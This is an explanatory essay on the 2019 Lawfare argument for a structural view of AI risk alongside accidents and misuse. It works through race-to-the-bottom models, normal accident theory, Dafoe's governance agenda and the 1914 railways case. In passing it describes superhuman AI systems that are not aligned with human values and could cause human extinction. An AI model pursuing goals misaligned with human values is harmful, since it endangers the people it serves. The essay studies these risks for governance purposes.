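# The 2019 shift from agent-centric to structural framings of AI risk

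## Accidents, misuse, agents and structure

In 2018, people who worried about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly worried that a system might go wrong or that a person might misuse it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse obscures a third source of harm. AI can change the incentives that people, companies and governments face, and their existing incentives affect how they build and use AI, so harm can follow even when every system works and nobody intends harm. They called this view the structural perspective. Critics say the idea is vague. It is also unclear whether 2019 was much of a turning point, because the article proposed to complement the older categories rather than replace them, and several of its ideas had already been published.

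### The two categories

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Both terms were in use by May 2016, when Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He also listed "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation, which could leave many people with worse jobs and make societies more unequal. He was less inclined to work on these risks because he expected the harms to develop gradually, with time to respond, and to be less extreme than the worst accidents or misuses. He also thought they were already somewhat less neglected.

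Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the accident-misuse split "a prevailing approach in the field", which seems about right, but there were other ways to divide the risks, even within Open Philanthropy, an important funder. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the program officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, distinguished misalignment risks (will AI systems reliably do what people want?) from strategic risks (how will influential actors react as the systems grow more powerful?). Open Philanthropy's undated overview page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists "harmful societal effects" alongside misuse and accidents, which leaves room for risks that fit neither category.

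### What counts as an accident

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly. A designer has some task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for that task does harm that the designer did not expect. The six researchers classified accidents by where the process went wrong:

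- The designer may write down the wrong objective, meaning the quantity that the system learns to maximise. Even perfect learning would then lead to harm.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often (a person might need hours to judge one result properly), so that the system learns mostly from cheap substitutes.
- The objective may be right and the learning still go badly, because the training data were too thin or too unlike the place where the system ends up working.

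"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. Suppose the robot's designer rewards it for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is the quickest route. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but that penalty won't cover the electrical sockets, the walls, or anything else in the building that nobody thought to list.

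The remedies are technical. One is to penalise the robot according to how far the room's current state is from its starting state. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by other people, since those increase the distance too. A better version compares the room as it is with the room as it would have been had the robot done nothing. This avoids penalising the robot for other people's changes, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also discussed training across many tasks, so that a robot might learn what is generally worth avoiding, and running the riskier experiments in simulation.

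All of this is work for the people who design and train the system. Near the end, the paper lists "abuse" and "policy" as separate topics that deserve study.

### What counts as misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addresses the other category, misuse. The report had 26 authors, including Amodei and Dafoe, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It deliberately defines malicious use loosely, to include all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society".

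One of its invented scenarios also features a cleaning robot, of the same brand that a government ministry uses. The robot enters the ministry's underground car park at night and follows the ministry's own robots into the service lift. On the day of the attack it collects litter and sweeps corridors like the others until it visually detects the finance minister. Then it drives towards her, and a bomb hidden inside it explodes. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid for it in cash, but they can trace it no further. The robot worked as its sender intended, and better engineering would have made it a more dependable weapon.

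Most of the report's analysis concerns less dramatic matters, above all the cost of attacks. Spear phishing, for instance, is fraud by a message written for one particular victim. Doing it well takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to pick a worthwhile target, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. Attackers have therefore had to choose between many crude messages and a few good ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to automate the research and writing, which would let more people attack more targets, including targets that had not been worth the effort before.

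The remedies follow from this picture of an attacker looking for tools. Makers and distributors of drones and robots could harden their products or restrict sales. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or a central provider could let customers use a powerful system without giving them its technical details. The report also recommended red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points, and urged AI researchers to treat their work as dual-use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm.

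The line between the two categories was never very sharp. Take a hiring program that turns out to discriminate. Brundage and colleagues counted algorithmic bias among "unintentional forms of AI misuse", while Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of "accidental algorithmic bias", so the same harm lands in a different box depending on who is sorting. (The word "accident" has drawn objections of its own.)

A more important limit is the 2018 report's own scope, which excludes threats that arise from the interaction of actors who mean no harm. The report gives two examples: competing groups that cut corners on AI safety to get ahead, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. It calls such threats "real, important, and urgent" but leaves them for other work.

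### Agency and structure

Explanations of accident risk and misuse risk share an agent-centric framing, which traces harm to one person, group or system whose different behaviour would have prevented it. In both cases, that agent is near the end of the chain of events. The engineer should have been more careful with the objective, or the bomber should have been caught, deterred or refused the robot. "Agent" here means whoever could have acted differently, not an AI agent in the current sense of software that carries out tasks on its own, nor an agent in the technical sense that Amodei and colleagues apply to their cleaning robot.

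The distinction between agency and structure comes from the social sciences. Agency is people's capacity to act independently and make their own choices. Structure is the set of lasting arrangements that limit or steer those choices, such as laws, prices, ownership and other people's behaviour. Social scientists have long argued over which explains more of human behaviour.

An ordinary case shows why the word "structure" is useful alongside "agent". The political theorist Iris Marion Young opened a lecture, published as *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), with the case of a single mother called Sandy. A developer has bought the building where Sandy and her two children live and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy spends more than three hours a day commuting, on two buses each way, to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She decides to use the move to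 find somewhere closer to work, but it still has to be on a bus line.

In a version of the example with numbers (not Young's), ten households in Sandy's position are looking for a cheap flat on a bus line near the mall, and there are eight such flats. Even if the landlords charge ordinary rents and treat applicants fairly, the bus company runs its buses where it has passengers, and every household searches sensibly, two households will have nowhere to live. Sandy's may be one of them.

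Changing the conduct of any one person in Sandy's case would affect who suffers, but hardly change how many people do. If a kind landlord made sure that Sandy got one of the eight flats, some other family would go without. The same would happen if Sandy searched harder. The old owner could be blamed for letting the building fall apart, but the developer could just as well have bought a sound building.

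The city council is also an agent, and it could permit more flats. But this would help by changing the conditions under which everyone else chooses, and an investigator who looked only for the person at fault might never consider the council. A structural explanation also accepts that Sandy, the landlords and the developer all make choices, and it concerns the options they had.

Specialists use "structure" in more than one sense. Wendt (1987), in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory*, compared two schools that both claimed to offer structural theories of world politics. Neorealists explain what states do by the competition between them, so the states come first and structure constrains their choices. World-system theorists start from the world economy and hold that structure generates the states themselves. Wendt thought both schools missed that agents and structures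 make each other. The discussion of AI has mostly used the more modest, constraining sense, in which structure is the environment and incentives within which people, firms and states decide.

### Externalities and collective action problems

The economic concept of an externality makes "incentives" more precise. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. The broken vase is a small example, since the robot's reward does not count the owner's loss. Amodei and colleagues remarked that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. Brundage and colleagues gave a larger example. When a company fails to use available defences to protect its data, or sells devices that criminals can easily hijack, much of the damage falls on people who cannot improve the company's defences. They concluded that regulation might have to change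 the company's incentive.

A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Suppose that ten firms sell internet-connected cameras. It costs a firm €3 million to make its cameras secure. If a firm skips this, criminals take over its cameras and use them to attack company websites, and the attacks cost each of the ten firms €1 million, the careless firm included. One firm's carelessness therefore does €10 million of damage, of which €9 million is an externality. The total cost to any one firm, in millions of euros, depends on what it does and on what the others do:

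| | The other nine secure their cameras | The other nine skip it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm secures its cameras | 3 | 12 |
| This firm skips it | 1 | 10 |

Skipping is €2 million cheaper for each firm whatever the others do. So all ten skip, and each loses €10 million instead of the €3 million it would have lost if all had taken care. With n firms, a cost of care c, and a harm h that each careless firm does to every firm, including itself, the trap exists whenever h < c < nh, which here is 1 < 3 < 10.

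The attacks were misuse, since criminals hijacked the cameras, and the cameras were also badly designed. But neither description explains why all ten firms sold cameras that they knew how to secure. Reforming one firm would not help much either. If one conscientious manager pays the €3 million while the other nine carry on, the total damage falls from €100 million to €90 million, and the manager's own firm ends up €2 million worse off.

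A rule that binds every firm would help. All ten should be willing to sign a pact to secure their cameras if someone can check that they comply, because each would lose €3 million instead of €10 million. Fining each firm that doesn't secure its cameras more than €2 million would have the same effect, without requiring managers to be more scrupulous.

The pact depends on the damage coming back to the firms. If the criminals attack only hospitals and not the camera makers, the externality is the whole €10 million per careless firm. The firms then have no collective action problem among themselves, because they lose nothing when all of them are careless and would each lose €3 million by signing. A fine can still work, but it now has to exceed €3 million, and someone other than the firms has to want it and be able to collect it.

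## Structural arguments about AI before 2019

More than five years before the 2019 article, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a trap similar to the camera makers', in which every firm skips a precaution that all would be better off taking. The report models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has taken too few, everyone suffers.

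### A race to build the first AI

Each of the n teams in the model has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Complete safety lowers a team's score by only one point, so capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can beat a much more capable one when µ is small.

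A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster, because it would harm them all. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

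Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.) A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the races that the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams that is one race in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

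s = µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, cutting doesn't pay, and every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, because it wins half the time and its AI works in half of those cases. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 1/2. But if they agreed to do so and one team broke the agreement by cutting its safety to about 0.82, that team would win two races in three instead of one in two, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54. The other team would then do better by cutting its safety too, and the cuts would continue until both teams reached s = 1/2.

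With five teams instead of two, each chooses s = 1/5 and 80% of races end in disaster. Each team wins less often, so its own carelessness hurts it less often, but cutting safety improves its odds of winning exactly as much as before. In the two-team race, halving the enmity to e = 0.5 removes the danger because both teams then choose complete safety. Doubling µ has the same effect.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones compensate by taking more risk. If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if winning that way is worth no more than letting the leader win, which means s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up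 a reason to undercut it. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

These are the formulas for all three cases (x is a team's own capability, and safety never exceeds 1):

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster, smaller µ | Probability of disaster, larger µ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
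| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Putting numbers into them gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
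| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety (µ) and on how much the teams dislike each other.

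More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than between two.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that funders could favour technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage, which amounts to raising µ. Teams could also merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Secrecy is harder to judge, because it lowers the risk in some versions of the race but hinders the trust that would reduce enmity.

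These results don't show how dangerous a real AI race would be. µ and e are not measured quantities, and real developers revise their precautions many times, under laws and with customers watching. The teams' payoffs also exclude harm to people outside the race, so in the model the teams would be no more careful even if a disaster would harm billions of bystanders.

The disaster in the model is still an accident in the ordinary sense, because the AI does something its makers did not want. The race explains why competent makers who fear an accident would accept a 50% chance of one. This argument concerns the causes of accident risk and doesn't require a third category of harm.

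By 2017 the worry was common enough to have produced a "Race Avoidance" principle, under which AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Conn (2017) discussed it in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article for the non-profit Future of Life Institute. If the model is even roughly right, urging teams to follow the principle is a weak remedy. A team that follows it while its rivals don't will win less often, so the AI that everyone has to live with will more often come from a team that ignored it.

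### Normal accidents

In the race model, the danger comes from teams that choose to take too few precautions. Long before, the sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents that are hard to blame even on a choice like that. He developed normal accident theory after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) explained normal accident theory and applied it to AI. According to the theory, serious accidents are "normal", or to be expected, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot watch directly and must infer from how the whole system behaves. Tight coupling means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. One of Maas's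 examples is the American nuclear force, whose warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts were so closely linked that small faults could grow into major false alarms.

An investigator of such an accident may find a stuck valve or a tired operator, but replacing them leaves a system in which other small faults can combine. Maas argues that extra safeguards don't reliably help either, because each one is another part that can fail unnoticed, and operators may come to trust it too much.

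That last point can be overstated. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which looks like a textbook normal accident, automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. Dafoe (2018) noted in *AI Governance* that automated safety mechanisms, not human intervention, stopped the crash.

Maas thought many AI systems fit Perrow's description because they are opaque and act fast, but he made exceptions. An algorithm that gives biased advice on prison sentences works through slow human institutions, which leaves some time to notice the errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share what they learn from failures.

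Neither exception holds on a battlefield, where acting faster gives an advantage and rivals have strong reasons to keep their failures secret. Maas cited the race model at this point, and the two ideas fit together well, although they concern different structures. Perrow's structure is the way parts and people are connected within a system, and it would produce accidents even if the operator had no competitors. The race model's structure is the set of incentives between organisations. Competition can make Perrow's problem worse by pushing people to build faster and more tightly coupled systems than they would otherwise choose.

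### Military races and race rhetoric

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar argument to the American military in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that deterrence, a major justification for the United States' pursuit of technological superiority over its rivals, reduces attacks but not accidents. Fear of retaliation may keep an enemy from deliberately releasing a virus, but it doesn't prevent a leak from the enemy's laboratory.

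Superiority may even increase the danger. New military technology nearly always spreads soon after its invention, often to states that spend less on safety. American advances can therefore end up with less careful states, whose accidents may cross borders. Danzig was sceptical of the usual reassurance that humans will stay "in the loop". CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) gives one reason for such scepticism: machines can react faster than people, and speed wins battles, so militaries have an incentive to give machines control even though the results could be catastrophic.

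Danzig's most demanding recommendation was that the United States help its opponents control their own technology through agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. This makes sense if one country's safety depends on precautions that another country takes, but would be odd if the problem were only malice or only bad engineering at home. Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, so his case rests on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks.

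In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both an actual AI race and the "AI race" narrative. They worried that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked at how AI researchers might respond, and at other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

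In the two-team example above, a false belief about a rival is enough to make a team less safe. At µ = 1 and e = 1, a team that expects its rival to be completely safe does best with a safety level of about 0.82. If it wrongly believes that the rival has already cut to 0.5, it does best by cutting to 0.5 too. The belief then looks justified to anyone watching from the other side. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

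### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, which he published in August 2018, comes closest to a general structural account. It is a list of research questions more than fifty pages long, and Dafoe intended it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who cared about extreme risks. Zwetsloot is among the people whom he thanked for contributing. Near the beginning, Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

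- Robust totalitarianism, in which surveillance, lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons shift power from the public to elites and especially to leaders.
- War between great powers, including nuclear war. AI could create an advantage in striking first, shift the balance of power, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- Superhuman AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values, which could lead to human extinction.
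- Value erosion from competition, in which each competitor repeatedly has to choose between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting so as to keep its power and wealth.

Misalignment is an accident risk. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, Dafoe added that this risk is probably much greater if laboratories or countries are racing. Totalitarianism is mostly a misuse risk, since somebody has to use the tools to dominate other people. It also has a structural side, because dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that check.

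The other two do not require an accident or misuse. A false alarm or an aggressive leader could start a great-power war, but so could a government that sees its rival about to pull ahead and decides to fight now instead of later. In that last case, every AI system involved might be working as intended and used only for ordinary defence policy.

Value erosion is the purest case and the hardest to picture. Suppose there are ten equally rich countries. Nine put everything they can into growth, and their economies grow at 5% a year. The tenth gives its citizens short working hours and strong privacy, which they value, and grows at 3%. After fifty years, the tenth country's share of the group's wealth has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and after a century it is below 2%. The country is far richer than when it began, and nobody has attacked it. But if security and influence depend on relative wealth,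 its citizens will have to reconsider their short hours every few years, and each time the argument for giving them up will be a little stronger, even though all ten countries might have preferred shorter hours.

The example depends heavily on how steep the trade-off is. If the tenth country grew at 4.9% instead, it would still have about 9% of the wealth after a century. Dafoe called the trade-off "steep" but did not show that AI would make it so. His agenda also describes a related but more concrete idea, a race to the bottom in which countries cut taxes to keep AI companies from leaving. He treated even this as an open question, since AI companies might be too tied to particular places to move.

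Dafoe described all four risks as negative externalities that are unusually hard to manage because they can be extreme and hard to predict, and because they cross borders and generations. This description fits both an unaligned AI and a preventive war, so it applies regardless of whether a risk is classed as accident or misuse. A laboratory that takes a risk with the whole world has the same kind of incentive problem as a camera maker whose insecure products harm others, though the harms differ.

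Dafoe concluded that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. Without them, coming through safely might take a technical miracle. The claim is strong, even with the hedges. It is also somewhat loose, because he counted norms and political arrangements as institutions, and it is hard to think of a successful response without any of these.

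It is more doubtful that institutions would be sufficient. An institution can't align an AI system itself, but it can give the people trying to do so more time and money, and it can stop others from rushing ahead. How much this helps depends on the safety-performance trade-off, in which developers give up speed, capability or market position for more caution. Dafoe set out a range of views on how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system. On the optimistic view, it adds perhaps 1% to 10%, and modest rules might be enough. On the most pessimistic view, it more than doubles the cost, and an institution would have to hold back every serious competitor, possibly for years.

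Dafoe did not expect such institutions to be easy to establish. He thought AI was in several respects less suited to international agreements than other fields, for example because compliance would be hard to verify and a country that complied could lose badly to one that cheated. In the race model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. Dafoe left open whether this holds in general, and pointed to a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

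### What was still missing

By the autumn of 2018, most parts of the structural argument were in print, including a general name and an explicit contrast with accidents and misuse, though these two were easy to miss. In the chapter on AI safety, Dafoe gave one paragraph to what he called "AI systemic risks", a framing he considered relatively neglected. He meant bad outcomes that emerge from "a system of competing and cooperating agents" and that AI can amplify. His example was inadvertent nuclear war, which AI could make more likely "not because of an *accident* or *misuse*" but by changing the strategic situation faster than people could build the understanding, norms and institutions to cope.

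Dafoe did little more with the idea there. In the next paragraph he used a different name for the third category, writing of "accident, misuse, and emergent risks". He also did not use the idea to sort his own four sources of catastrophic risk.

Other writers used only two categories. Maas divided the challenges of AI into "(ab)use" and "accident". Under "(ab)use" he put both mass unemployment and the danger that better sensors would expose missile submarines and destabilize nuclear deterrence, though either could happen without anyone abusing AI. He partly acknowledged this by putting "ab" in brackets and by remarking that many of the greatest challenges come from "systemic use by many actors".

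The concepts needed for a fuller account already existed. Zwetsloot (2018) compiled a reading list on AI and international security in July, with sections on bargaining, signalling and deterrence, which political scientists use to explain how states can end up in conflicts that neither side wanted. But none of these works focused mainly on how structural risks differ from accidents and misuse, or argued that dividing risks into those two categories causes people to overlook others. Neither "systemic" nor "emergent" had become the standard name for the risks that this division leaves out.

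## The argument of the February 2019 Lawfare article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the missing comparison in February 2019, in a short article for people who work on AI policy. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the two political scientists worried that policymakers would prepare for too few kinds of problem with too few kinds of solution. Set out in steps (the numbering is not theirs), the argument is this:

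1. People who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in the chain of events leading to harm. That step is either a person who misused the technology or a system that behaved in an unintended way.
2. Policy then aims at the last step, for example through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment for culpable individuals.
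3. The chain is often much longer. In particular, a technology can change people's environment and incentives even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.
4. In many such situations, the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently.
5. So analysts who think only about accidents and misuse will miss some causes of harm and some remedies. They should add a structural perspective.

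The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which explains why replacing a careless engineer, the engineer's manager and the manager's director might not help much, since their successors would face the same pressures. Without premise 4, following the causal chain further back would only give an investigator more people to blame.

Premise 1 is the most doubtful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to introductory discussions of AI and to comments by scholars and journalists, but they didn't show how often people who use the two categories stop at the last step. Brundage and colleagues, for example, clearly didn't, since they had suggested in a report entirely about misuse that regulation might have to change companies' incentives. Still, the premise only describes a tendency, and analysts could plausibly overlook incentives when their categories don't include them.

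The conclusion is also modest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural perspective to "complement" the other two rather than replace them. An engineer who works on making vision systems reliable can accept the whole argument and continue that work. An argument for replacement would have to show that structure explains accidents and misuse so well that nobody needs to study the engineers or the criminals, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't attempt this. Their narrower argument is harder to refute, but it gives no estimate of how much of the risk from AI has structural causes, or of how much effort should go into them.

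### The test: changing one agent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished agency from structure by asking what would have happened if something had been different. People who use the agent-centric framing expect that a more careful engineer, or an attacker without access to the technology, would make harm much less likely. If the level of risk would instead "basically be left unchanged," the problem is structural.

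The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone explained in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that this is because many different people might set off the avalanche, and preventing it would mean stopping all of them.

Suppose each skier independently has a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche on a steep slope and a 2% chance on a gentler one. If there are n skiers and each has a chance p, the chance of an avalanche is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

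| Skiers | Risk on the steep slope | Risk if one skier stays at home | Risk if all ski on the gentler slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% | 33% |

With one skier, the risk depends entirely on that person's behaviour. With twenty, any one of them staying at home hardly changes it. But with five, one person's absence removes about a sixth of the risk, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as "basically unchanged". The test measures how structural a risk is, and any line between structural risks and the rest would be arbitrary.

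The answer also depends on who counts as an agent. A resort manager could eliminate the risk alone by closing the slope. But like the city council in Sandy's case, the manager would be changing everyone else's options, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted laws and regulation as structural remedies. So the test works better if "one agent" means someone acting under the rules, not someone who sets them.

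*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, still uses this test. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour". The definition also excludes harms that better alignment or safety controls in one AI system would have prevented, so the test now covers changes to an AI system's behaviour as well as a person's.

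The trigger is still a real cause. In a discussion of the philosopher Sally Haslanger's work, Sterken contrasts the "triggering causes" of an action with its "structuring causes". If a skier triggers an avalanche on a slope that was too steep, both the skier's action and the steepness of the slope belong in the explanation.

### The railways of 1914

The article's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to do so either fully or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered, but used the case to illustrate how a technology can do great harm even when it works as intended and nobody deliberately misuses it.

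The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest version of the claim, writing that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen, in a passage Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. According to Derrick's talk, a double-track line could carry 12 trains a day at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and 60 a day on the eve of war in 1914. A German army corps needed 280 trains in 1914, according to Peter Tsouras on the popular history site HistoryNet. A corps of that size would have occupied a double-track line for more than three weeks at the old rate but less than five days at the new one, so a delay of a few days mattered much more than it used to.

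Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its Schlieffen Plan was to send most of the army against France first, then turn east before Russia, which was slower to mobilise, was ready. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. On 29 July 1914 Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned the chancellor that the military situation was getting "less and less favorable by the day" (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Even a German government that badly wanted peace would have felt this pressure. Russia, in turn, had a reason to mobilise as far as possible before Germany noticed.

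The assassin of Archduke Franz Ferdinand matters a great deal to why war broke out in August 1914, but much less to why Europe was likely to have a war. As *Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009) puts it, "Assassinations don't generally cause wars"; this one did, through a chain of events that could have broken at many points. If the assassin had missed, there might well have been no war that August, but the risk over the following decade might have changed little. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that Europe could expect one serious crisis a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to war. The chance of war within ten years is then 65%, and removing one crisis lowers it only to 61%.

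Moltke fits the structural reading less easily. On 1 August the Kaiser, who had been led to believe that Britain would keep France neutral, asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. HistoryNet reports that General von Staab, who ran the army's railway department, learned of this answer only after the war and was outraged. In 1925 he published a book explaining how he could have moved a million men east in ten days.

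If Staab was right, the railways were more flexible than Moltke thought, and a different general in his place might have kept the war smaller. But Staab had his department's reputation to defend, and a plan is harder to carry out in a crisis than on paper. The planners also had little experience to draw on. According to The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation*, Russia was the only great power that had mobilised before, and the planners all agreed that there should be "no improvisation".

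Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *New Light on 1914?* about how far military schedules drove events. Trachtenberg considered it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he warned against taking this too far, because the military preparations had also frightened governments into negotiating. Copeland argued that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement on offer. If so, a German government with different aims would have made a great difference, and the railways mostly affected the timing.

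In his introduction, Jervis recalls teaching the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player version of the trap the camera makers faced. A student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" The question also applies to the avalanche comparison. German officers wrote the Schlieffen Plan, and governments built railways to suit their war plans, so much of the structure that constrained leaders in July 1914 came from earlier decisions by people who could have decided otherwise.

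Scholars even disagree about whether railways helped attackers or defenders. Van Evera (1984) argued that railways, like machine guns and barbed wire, helped defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. If he was right, the pressure to move first came at least partly from a mistake about the technology, and better military analysis might have reduced it without any change to the railways.

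This makes 1914 weak evidence that a technology working as intended can cause a war, but a better illustration of how one might. A disputed reading of history can still be useful. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Barbara Tuchman's similar account of inflexible mobilisation timetables mistaken, but of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### What to ask of a technology

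Zwetsloot and Dafoe turned the idea into questions that an analyst can ask of any new technology:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions overlap, so that other states find it harder to tell an aggressor from a country protecting itself? (A troop train looks much the same in either case.)
- Does it produce capabilities that have both civilian and harmful uses and could easily spread?
- Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding?
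- Does it create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance?
- Does it make competition look more winner-take-all?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, even teams that hate to lose will take care if carelessness doesn't help them win, which is a reason to ask the last two questions together.

These questions are useful prompts, but they don't measure anything. A "yes" to one question doesn't establish that a technology is dangerous on balance. Many useful technologies, for instance, have both civilian and military uses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concentrated on risk, but they also thought the structural perspective could reveal benefits from AI.

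### Two directions of influence

The questions above mostly concern how AI affects structure. According to the article, AI could push even competent and well-meaning decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. Its main example is that AI could make a country's nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, which would give that country a reason to escalate early in a crisis.

Another example is cyber operations. A state that wants to disrupt an enemy's network during a crisis usually has to break into it beforehand. The enemy, on discovering the intruder, can't easily tell whether it is there to watch for threats or to prepare an attack. Many analysts worried that AI would strengthen attack more than defence, which would give states more reason to break in early and to escalate quickly. Outside security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned three economic effects:

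- monopolies, if AI gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones;
- job losses, if replacing workers with machines becomes more attractive;
- loss of privacy, if it becomes easier to collect, distribute and sell data.

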